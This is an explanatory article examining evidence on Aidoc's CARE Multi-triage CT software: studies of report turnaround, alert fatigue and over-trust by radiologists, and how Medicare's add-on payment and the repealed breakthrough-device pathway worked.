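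The figures come from a white paper by AVIA, a firm that advises health systems on digital technology. Mercy commissioned the paper and calls it an independent review, but also describes it as coming from AVIA, Mercy and Aidoc. AVIA (2026) describes each of 50,749 incidental findings (ones unrelated to the reason for the scan) as "a patient whose path forward looked different because of it". According to Mercy's own summary, 5,642 patients received faster clinical attention, or one for every nine findings. A month earlier, Mercy (2026) had described the platform's benefit differently, as faster and more detailed results "about 27% more often than before".

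Platform figures give a rough idea of how often hospitals see flags. Aidoc says its software has analyzed over a million images at Mercy and flagged more than 120,000, or roughly 12%. Sutter Health's *AI Support at Scale Sets One Health System Apart* (2026) projected 17,000 flags from 740,000 images in a year, or 2.3%. The two hospital groups may count differently, and neither has published how many flags were correct. Before turning on the alerts, Sutter compared the software with its own radiologists on more than 10,000 cases, but it reported only that the results "closely aligned".

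### Lung clots at a Chicago hospital

The most detailed public data on an Aidoc tool in routine use come from the University of Chicago, where researchers and FDA scientists studied the company's software for blood clots in the lung. They also checked their queueing model in this study. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* covers 11,252 chest scans of adults with a suspected clot, 4,694 from before the hospital installed the software and 6,558 from after. The researchers compared how long patients who did have a clot waited for a first preliminary report in the two periods. Aidoc did not take part in the study or pay for it.

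| Time to report, for scans with a clot | Before | After | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, average | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 22.2 minutes less (5.9 to 38.6 less) |
| Working hours, median | 35.4 minutes | 22.4 minutes | 13.0 minutes less |
| Nights, weekends and holidays, average | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes less (16.7 less to 11.1 more) |
| Nights, weekends and holidays, median | 24.7 minutes | 26.0 minutes | 1.3 minutes more |

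In working hours, the average wait for a report fell more than the median because the longest waits shrank most. One scan in 40 took more than seven hours to report before the software was introduced, and more than three hours and 19 minutes afterward. An alert should help the patients with the longest waits most, since somebody had apparently lost track of their scans.

Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat* reported the changes as drops of 32.2% and 6.3%. The caveat was that the software helped when the department was busy but hardly at all when it was quiet. Queueing theory predicts this difference, but the Chicago hospital's data alone can't establish it. The average saving was 19 minutes larger in working hours than at other times, and the 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published intervals, runs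 from 2 minutes smaller to 41 minutes larger.

The COVID-19 pandemic also makes the two periods harder to compare. The "before" period lasted 23 months from January 2018 and the "after" period 29 months, so the software arrived around the end of 2019 and was in use for the first two years of the pandemic. Between the two periods, the share of scans that showed a clot rose from 13.3% to 16.2%, and the share from outpatients fell from 11.1% to 7.1%. If outpatients' scans tend to wait longest, the average wait would have fallen somewhat even without the software.

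The researchers also excluded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the original set, because the records showed a report finished before the scan. Staff entered each scan's end time by hand, and evidently often did so late. The researchers argue that they treated both periods alike, so the difference between them should hardly be affected. That is plausible, but the exclusion mostly removes fast reports, since a report had to be finished before the recorded end time to be excluded. If the software produced more very fast reports, the study may underestimate its benefit.

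### Other hospitals, other results

The Chicago researchers did the study because earlier results on lung clots conflicted. They cite five groups, led by Batra, Rothenberg, Schmuelling, Topff and Savage. Three studied patients with a suspected clot, and two studied incidental clots, which are found on scans ordered for other reasons.

| Researchers | Type of clot | Change in time to report |
|---|---|---|
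| Batra and colleagues | Suspected | 12 minutes less, statistically significant |
| Rothenberg and colleagues | Suspected | From 52.1 to 44.0 minutes on average, not significant (p = 0.11) |
| Schmuelling and colleagues | Suspected | 7 minutes less on average, not significant (p = 0.911) |
| Topff and colleagues | Incidental | From a median of 7,772 minutes to 148 |
| Savage and colleagues | Incidental | No significant change (p = 0.26) |

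The results for suspected clots conflict less than they seem to. All three groups saw reports come 7 to 12 minutes sooner, and a difference that small is easy to miss when reporting times vary by hours. But Schmuelling and colleagues also measured how long patients spent in the emergency department, which is closer to what matters to a patient than the time of the report, and found no significant effect nine months after the software was installed.

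Results for incidental clots differ. Topff and colleagues saw the median time fall from more than five days to about two and a half hours. That saving is far larger than any emergency department could achieve, because a scan that nobody considers urgent can wait for days. This result is the best support from routine use for Aidoc's plan to run CARE Multi-triage on outpatient scans. However, Savage and colleagues found no clear improvement for incidental clots on chest and abdominal scans, so a hospital can't assume it would see the same saving.

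Savage and colleagues also found no improvement for brain hemorrhages in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*. Emergency radiologists and neuroradiologists read head scans without the software in one phase and with it in the next. The average time to report a hemorrhage was 147.1 minutes without it and 149.9 with it, according to Radiology Business. The radiologists already detected 98.6% of hemorrhages, so there was little room to improve their accuracy. Reporting could have been much faster, but the alerts, which appeared in a pop-up outside the worklist, did not speed it up.

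### Does the software reorder the worklist?

The pop-up may explain much of this. A 2025 systematic review by Momin, Cook and colleagues in *European Radiology* covered 38 studies and 138,423 images. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the review's main finding was that software that actively reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only sent a notification cut it by 7.6%. At those rates, a 90-minute turnaround would fall to about 51 minutes with reordering and 83 with notification.

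The average time saved also varied across four conditions, none of them abdominal. It was 29.7 minutes for chest diseases, 20.5 for stroke, 12.3 for lung clots and 4.3 for brain hemorrhages.

The gap between the two kinds of software is large, but it comes from comparing different hospitals. A department that reorders its worklist may also have a longer queue, where any kind of triage saves more time. Notification can also work well if it reaches people ready to act. In the Houston stroke trial, alerts went to the phones of the whole treatment team, and treatment began about 11 minutes sooner. An alert that radiologists can easily overlook probably saves little time, but the review does not show that notifications are useless.

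As cleared by the FDA, CARE Multi-triage is notification software, since it sends alerts and does not change the worklist. Aidoc's marketing suggests otherwise, with the slogan "One worklist" and a reference to cases that jump to the top of the list.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a hospital may be able to connect the alerts to its worklist so that flagged scans are marked or moved up automatically. In the Rochester trial, for example, flags from Aidoc's hemorrhage tool appeared on the worklist. Aidoc hasn't published how hospitals install the abdominal product. A hospital considering it should ask, since the choice could affect waiting times more than a difference of a percentage point or two in accuracy would. Automatic reordering would also visibly move unflagged scans down the list, making it harder to claim that the software deprioritizes nothing.

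Yi and colleagues consider it an open question how to protect urgent scans that the software misses and how to rank several suspected conditions. The queueing examples showed that both problems apply to CARE Multi-triage.

### What before-and-after comparisons can't rule out

The Chicago researchers and Savage's group each compared reporting times at a hospital before and after it started using the software. This kind of comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

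Staffing is the most important example. In the queueing example with a 90-minute average wait, a second radiologist reduced the wait to about two and a half minutes for everyone. A hospital that hired one in the same year it installed the software would see much shorter waits and could easily credit the software by mistake. The Chicago researchers had no staffing records, so they couldn't adjust for it.

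Reporting times may also improve for reasons other than the software. Trainees get faster with practice, and a hospital may tighten its rules for phoning in urgent results when it installs triage software. Radiologists who know that managers are watching their reporting times may speed up for a few months. Hospitals are most likely to buy such software when their backlog is unusually bad, so the next year might have been better without it.

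The same weakness can hide a benefit. Mercy says its imaging volumes are growing by 12% to 15% a year. In the queueing example, a rise from 5.4 to 5.7 scans an hour, less than 6%, doubles the average wait. If a hospital's workload grew that much while it was introducing the software, unchanged reporting times could mean the software had helped considerably. Null results from before-and-after studies should therefore be treated as cautiously as positive ones.

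Hospitals could use records they already have to check whether triage is what speeds up the reports. If it is, scans without the finding should take a little longer to report after the software arrives, because flagged scans now go ahead of them. If those scans are also reported faster, the likely explanation is more staff or less work. Readers can't do this check with the Chicago paper because it gives reporting times only for patients with a clot.

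Better data may be on the way. In August 2026, twelve US health systems formed a consortium with Aidoc and plan to measure how AI affects the safety, quality and speed of diagnosis at their sites, according to AuntMinnie's *Twelve health systems form Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc*. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that the members, which include WellSpan, Mercy and Sutter, together care for nearly 20 million patients a year. If they installed CARE Multi-triage on different dates, the hospitals still waiting for it would show what changes were happening without it. Because Aidoc provides the technical infrastructure, the members would do well to commit beforehand to publishing the results for each product, good or bad.

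### How radiologists respond to flags

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. The Chicago study is a poor guide to how serious this would be for an abdominal tool. The lung-clot software raised an estimated two or three flags a day, of which about 63% were correct, based on the accuracy Aidoc reported to the FDA and the share of patients with a clot. In the earlier abdominal example, where 15% of scans have an urgent finding, CARE Multi-triage would flag about 35 of every 100 scans, and 20 of those flags would be false. Radiologists who respond promptly to three alerts a day may not respond as promptly to 35.

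False flags take up radiologists' time and try their patience. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms "can slow radiology down", because radiologists must check which detections are true. A triage flag should take less time to check than a mark on the image, since the radiologist has to read the scan anyway. But CARE Multi-triage doesn't show where a suspected abscess is, so a careful radiologist may search for a while before deciding that there isn't one.

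Because the department in the same queueing example is nearly at capacity, one extra minute spent on each false flag would raise the average wait for all scans from 90 minutes to about 115. Flagged scans would still be read quickly, so almost all the added waiting would fall on patients whose scans were not flagged.

It is unclear whether radiologists actually lose that minute. In *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents and Attendings*, Mansuri, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) set out to compare reading times at Emory University before and after it introduced triage for lung clots and brain hemorrhages. They noted that researchers usually measure turnaround and that little data exists on how long the reading itself takes. At the start of 2026, Sutter Health projected that Aidoc's platform would reduce interpretation time by up to 30%, but it didn't explain how triage alone would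 make reading faster.

There seems to be no survey of radiologists who use CARE Multi-triage. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that frequent use of radiology AI in general may increase the risk of burnout, particularly when workloads are high. The software may not be the cause, because overworked departments are also the most likely to buy it. Still, the link is a reason to doubt that radiologists will necessarily find more alerts helpful.

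A radiologist can also trust the software too much. In the hemorrhage study by Savage and colleagues, specificity was 99.8% without the software and 99.3% with it. Radiologists therefore wrongly reported a hemorrhage in about 2 of every 1,000 patients who didn't have one when working without the software, and in about 7 when working with it. False flags may have led to some of these errors, although the scans read with the software were different from those read without it. The true difference could be larger. The panel that determined the correct diagnoses reviewed every scan on which the radiologist and the software disagreed, but only some of those on which they agreed, so it could have missed cases where both were wrong.

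For abdominal scans, misplaced trust in a missing flag worries me less as a matter of the software's accuracy than of its scope.

In the example, only about one unflagged scan in 145 shows any of the 11 findings. A radiologist who sees nothing urgent on one unflagged scan after another could easily start to leave them for later or read them faster. But an unflagged scan may show pancreatitis or an inflamed gallbladder, which the software doesn't look for, or the software may have skipped the scan because it was mislabeled. Aidoc calls the product a "safety net" for busy emergency departments, which could encourage this mistake.

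Aidoc requires users to view the full images whether or not there is a flag, but this protects patients only if radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as they did before using the tool. Researchers have rarely checked whether they do. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation rather than in use by radiologists. A hospital could check by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of unflagged scans every month, starting before it turns on the alerts, and comparing how many urgent findings the first reader missed before and after.

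## What Medicare required before agreeing to pay

Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, now pays hospitals extra for using CARE Multi-triage. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, announced the decision on 31 July 2026. From 1 October, a hospital can receive up to $137.53 per inpatient case. According to *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the rule by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, Aidoc had to show that the software met a cost test but not that it benefits patients.

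### A fixed sum for each hospital stay

Medicare generally pays a hospital one sum for an inpatient stay, whatever the stay costs. According to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)*, CMS sorts stays into diagnosis-related groups (DRGs), mainly by the patient's diagnosis, procedures and complications. Each group has a weight that reflects the usual cost of treating its patients, and the payment is a base rate multiplied by that weight. The base rate for operating costs is now about $6,850 before local adjustments, so a hospital receives about $11,000 for a stay in a group with a weight of 1.6.

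A hospital keeps the difference if it spends $10,000 on such a patient and covers the shortfall if it spends $13,000. Hospitals therefore already have a reason to buy tools that shorten stays. If earlier flags got patients treated and home a day sooner, the hospital would keep the savings even without an extra payment.

CMS calculates the weights from old bills, so they don't yet reflect the cost of new products. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, it used bills for stays in fiscal 2025, before CARE Multi-triage was on the market. The new technology add-on payment covers part of a product's cost until the weights reflect it. CMS doesn't cut other hospital payments to fund these add-ons, and it expects to spend about $1.7 billion on them in fiscal 2027.

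### How much a hospital receives

Under the federal regulation, in eCFR's *Additional payment for new medical service or technology*, a hospital gets an add-on only if the stay cost more than the full DRG payment. Medicare then pays the smaller of two amounts:

add-on = the lesser of 65% × (cost of the technology) and 65% × (cost of the stay − DRG payment)

The maximum payment of $137.53 is 65% of the software's average cost, according to the American College of Radiology's summary, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System Final Rule*. The average cost is therefore about $212 per case.

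Suppose a patient with a blocked bowel falls into a group that pays $11,000, and the hospital uses the software on her scan.

| Cost of the stay, including the software | Amount above the DRG payment | 65% of that amount | Add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,900 | None | None | None |
| $11,100 | $100 | $65 | $65 |
| $11,300 | $300 | $195 | $137.53 |
| $15,000 | $4,000 | $2,600 | $137.53 |

If a stay costs $11,100, the hospital receives less than half the maximum. It gets the full $137.53 only when the stay costs at least $212 more than the DRG payment, and even then it pays 35% of the software's cost. Medicare estimates the cost of a stay by multiplying the hospital's charges by its ratio of costs to charges. At the national average ratio of about 0.23, charges of roughly $47,500 count as a cost of $11,100.

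None of these amounts depends on what the software did for the patient. The hospital can receive the same add-on whether the flag got the scan read an hour sooner or appeared after the radiologist had already opened the scan.

### The evidence behind the decision

CMS normally requires a technology to be new, costly enough to make the DRG payment inadequate, and a substantial clinical improvement over what is already available. CARE Multi-triage had to meet only the cost requirement, because its breakthrough designation let Aidoc use an "alternative pathway". This pathway treated breakthrough devices as new and waived the clinical improvement requirement, provided the FDA had authorized the device for the designated use by 1 May 2026. CMS created the pathway in 2019 to improve patients' access to new technology, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS and FDA Propose Major Changes for Breakthrough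 Devices* (2026).

Medicare's cost test determines whether a payment is inadequate by comparing a threshold with the total charges for stays in which hospitals use the technology. A $212 product can therefore pass, even when the payment is $11,000, if the patients who receive it are expensive to treat for other reasons.

CMS asked for public comments before deciding. Aidoc wrote in support of the software's clinical impact and agreed with the proposed cost. CMS then approved the payment without changing the amount.

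The waived test was much better suited to the claim that triage software gets patients treated sooner. An applicant can pass it by showing that a technology diagnoses a condition earlier than existing methods and that the earlier diagnosis changes how doctors manage the patient, or by showing better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays. Aidoc's accuracy test measured none of these. CMS doesn't require a randomized trial, though, and will consider unpublished data, case studies and white papers. Hospital records showing that surgeons operated sooner on flagged patients might have been enough.

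In 2026, CMS approved 16 of the 17 breakthrough devices it considered in the final rule and rejected one, which had missed the deadline for FDA authorization. It approved only three of the seven technologies on the traditional pathway.

One of the four that CMS turned down was Command Center, hospital software that recommends insulin doses. CMS found it substantially similar to its predicate and therefore no longer new. Any company with a 510(k) clearance faces this risk because it has to convince the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to an older one, then convince CMS that it is not substantially similar to one. Kushal Kadakia, who studies device regulation, described a long-standing "tension" between equivalence and clinical improvement in *Medicare eliminates key pathways used by 'breakthrough' devices for extra payments* (Palmer, 2026).

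Aidoc could probably have passed the newness test anyway. CMS considers two technologies substantially similar only if they work in a similar way, fall into the same DRGs and address similar diseases in similar patients. Appendicitis and kidney stones are different from a torn aorta. Showing clinical improvement would have been harder.

### What does software cost per patient?

The cost per case of a stent is its price. Hospitals often buy software by subscription, so its cost per case depends on how many patients the fee is divided among. If a hospital pays $212,000 a year and uses the software on 1,000 patients, the cost is $212 each. With 4,000 patients, it is $53. The cost also depends on which patients are counted. If the hospital scans 4,000 people and admits 1,000, the cost per case is $212 only if the whole fee is divided among the inpatients alone.

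For 2027, CMS received several applications for subscription products and asked the public how to calculate their cost, including whether to update that cost every year using the latest subscriber data. It left its method unchanged but said it might return to the question. For these products, CMS reviews the applicant's estimate of the average cost per patient and the assumptions about use behind that estimate. Outsiders can't always check these figures, because CMS withholds cost and volume data that applicants mark as confidential.

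The amounts for different products vary widely:

| Software | What it does | Maximum add-on | Implied cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device | Warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection | $61.84 | $95 |
| CARE Multi-triage | Flags 11 findings on body CT | $137.53 | $212 |
| Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage – OH | Flags one condition on head CT, a blockage that makes fluid build up in the brain | $241.39 | $371 |
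| InVision Precision Cardiac Amyloid | Looks for signs of a rare heart disease on ultrasound videos | $2,275 | $3,500 |

Medicare's add-on payment gives a hospital up to $104 more per case for the Annalise tool than for Aidoc's, although the Annalise tool looks for one condition instead of 11. The payment is based on a product's price, so it is a poor measure of how useful the product is.

CMS first proposed a maximum payment of $162.50 for InVision's product, which implies a cost of $250. The company then submitted a new cost figure of $3,500, citing the rarity of the disease, the product's value to patients and the expense of computing hardware. CMS accepted it, and the maximum rose fourteenfold. Rarity can legitimately raise the cost per case, since fewer patients share the fixed expenses. Value to patients is a reason to charge more, but CMS did not require the company to prove that value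 under this pathway.

### Patients the payment leaves out

Medicare pays the add-on only for inpatient stays. Someone who comes to the emergency department with mild diverticulitis, has a CT and goes home is an outpatient, so the hospital gets no add-on even if the software flagged the scan. If the hospital admits the patient, the scan normally becomes part of the inpatient bill and the stay may qualify. Medicare also makes extra payments, called pass-through payments, for new devices used on outpatients, but a company has to apply for those separately.

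The add-on also applies only to traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals directly. More than half of people on Medicare now have private Medicare Advantage plans instead, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026).

Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) described the add-on as a payment "for the cost of adopting Aidoc's AI". It would probably cover a modest part of that cost. If a hospital runs the software on 10,000 scans a year, 1,500 of them might each come from a separate inpatient stay under traditional Medicare. If half of those stays cost enough to qualify for the maximum payment and the other half receive nothing, the hospital would receive about $103,000, or roughly $10 per scan. At $212 per stay, the software would cost about $317,000 for the 1,500 stays,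 about three times what the hospital would receive.

Excluding patients who go home makes some sense, because people with dying bowel or a bleeding spleen nearly always stay in the hospital. But a false alarm on an outpatient's scan takes a radiologist as much time as one on an inpatient's. Radiologists also receive none of the add-on payment, because Medicare pays physicians separately.

### Why CMS closed the pathway

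In the same rule, CMS repealed the alternative pathway for applications from fiscal 2028 onward. It said it had become concerned about how little it evaluated these applications, and that extra payments should go to technologies with a demonstrated benefit. A device can receive breakthrough designation before any clinical data exist, and CMS pointed out that later FDA authorization does not establish that the device delivers the hoped-for benefit. CMS also thought the pathway might have weakened companies' incentive to collect outcomes data on Medicare patients.

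The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, supported the repeal. According to Becker's Spine Review's *CMS repeals breakthrough device fast track for new tech payments*, the commission had opposed the pathway since CMS first proposed it, arguing that Medicare rather than the FDA should decide how to spend Medicare's money. Another commenter cited research on breakthrough devices that had received outpatient pass-through payments, which found that fewer than two-thirds of the supporting studies had met any of their main effectiveness goals.

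Vinay Rathi, a health policy researcher at Ohio State University, told Palmer that growth in eligible devices and federal spending may also have influenced the decision. The FDA had granted 1,320 breakthrough designations by 30 June 2026, according to its *Breakthrough Devices Program*. Supporters of the pathway told CMS that applications for add-on payments had risen by 161% between 2020 and 2027, but they took this growth as a sign that the pathway was working.

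Many commenters wanted CMS to reform the pathway instead of repealing it. They argued that it encouraged hospitals to adopt important devices early, and that CMS had presented no data showing wasted money or harm to patients. The American College of Cardiology also objected, according to its *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026). Antibiotic developers complained that their trials can't easily show an improvement. These trials usually test whether a new drug is no worse than an existing one, because giving a placebo to patients with serious infections would be unethical.

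Device makers' best objection is that they may have too little time to collect outcome data. A 510(k) usually requires no clinical trial, so a company may have to start collecting the data after clearance, when the two to three years in which its product counts as new have already begun.

Requiring a long trial could have shortened the period in which Aidoc received add-on payments. CMS counts CARE Multi-triage as new from 7 January 2026. Under its rules, payments can continue through the fiscal year in which the third anniversary falls, which ends in September 2029. That fits the three years reported in AuntMinnie's *CMS approves Medicare add-on payment for Aidoc CT triage AI*. If Aidoc had needed a year-long trial and started it on the day of clearance, the results would have arrived in early 2027, probably too late for payments starting that October. It could then have applied for fiscal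 2029, leaving one year of add-on payments instead of three.

CMS replied that its evidence rules are flexible and don't always require direct comparisons or published studies. It added that Medicare still covers technologies without an add-on, paying for them through the ordinary DRG payment. The repeal therefore removes a subsidy for early adoption, but hospitals can still buy the product. This answer is reasonable for triage software, which costs little compared with a hospital stay, but less convincing for an implant that costs tens of thousands of dollars, because a hospital could lose a lot of money on every patient who receives one.

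Under the old pathway, Aidoc also had little financial reason to test whether its software speeds up treatment, because a favorable trial would not raise the add-on payment and an unfavorable one could hurt sales.

CMS included a transition period in the repeal. Devices that had breakthrough designation by 30 September 2026 and receive FDA authorization by 1 May 2028 can still apply through the old pathway for fiscal 2028 and 2029. Products CMS has already approved, including CARE Multi-triage, remain eligible for their payments. Aidoc's report-drafting tool, First Read, met the September deadline, so it could qualify without proof of clinical improvement if the FDA authorizes it in time.

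CMS and the FDA have proposed RAPID, a faster route to Medicare coverage for breakthrough devices that show positive health outcomes before they reach the market (CMS, 2026). According to FDA Law Blog's *RAPID Device Coverage*, it would exclude most devices that go through the 510(k) process, even though more than 40% of authorized breakthrough devices reached the market that way. A future triage tool with the same kind of clearance and evidence as CARE Multi-triage would probably not qualify.
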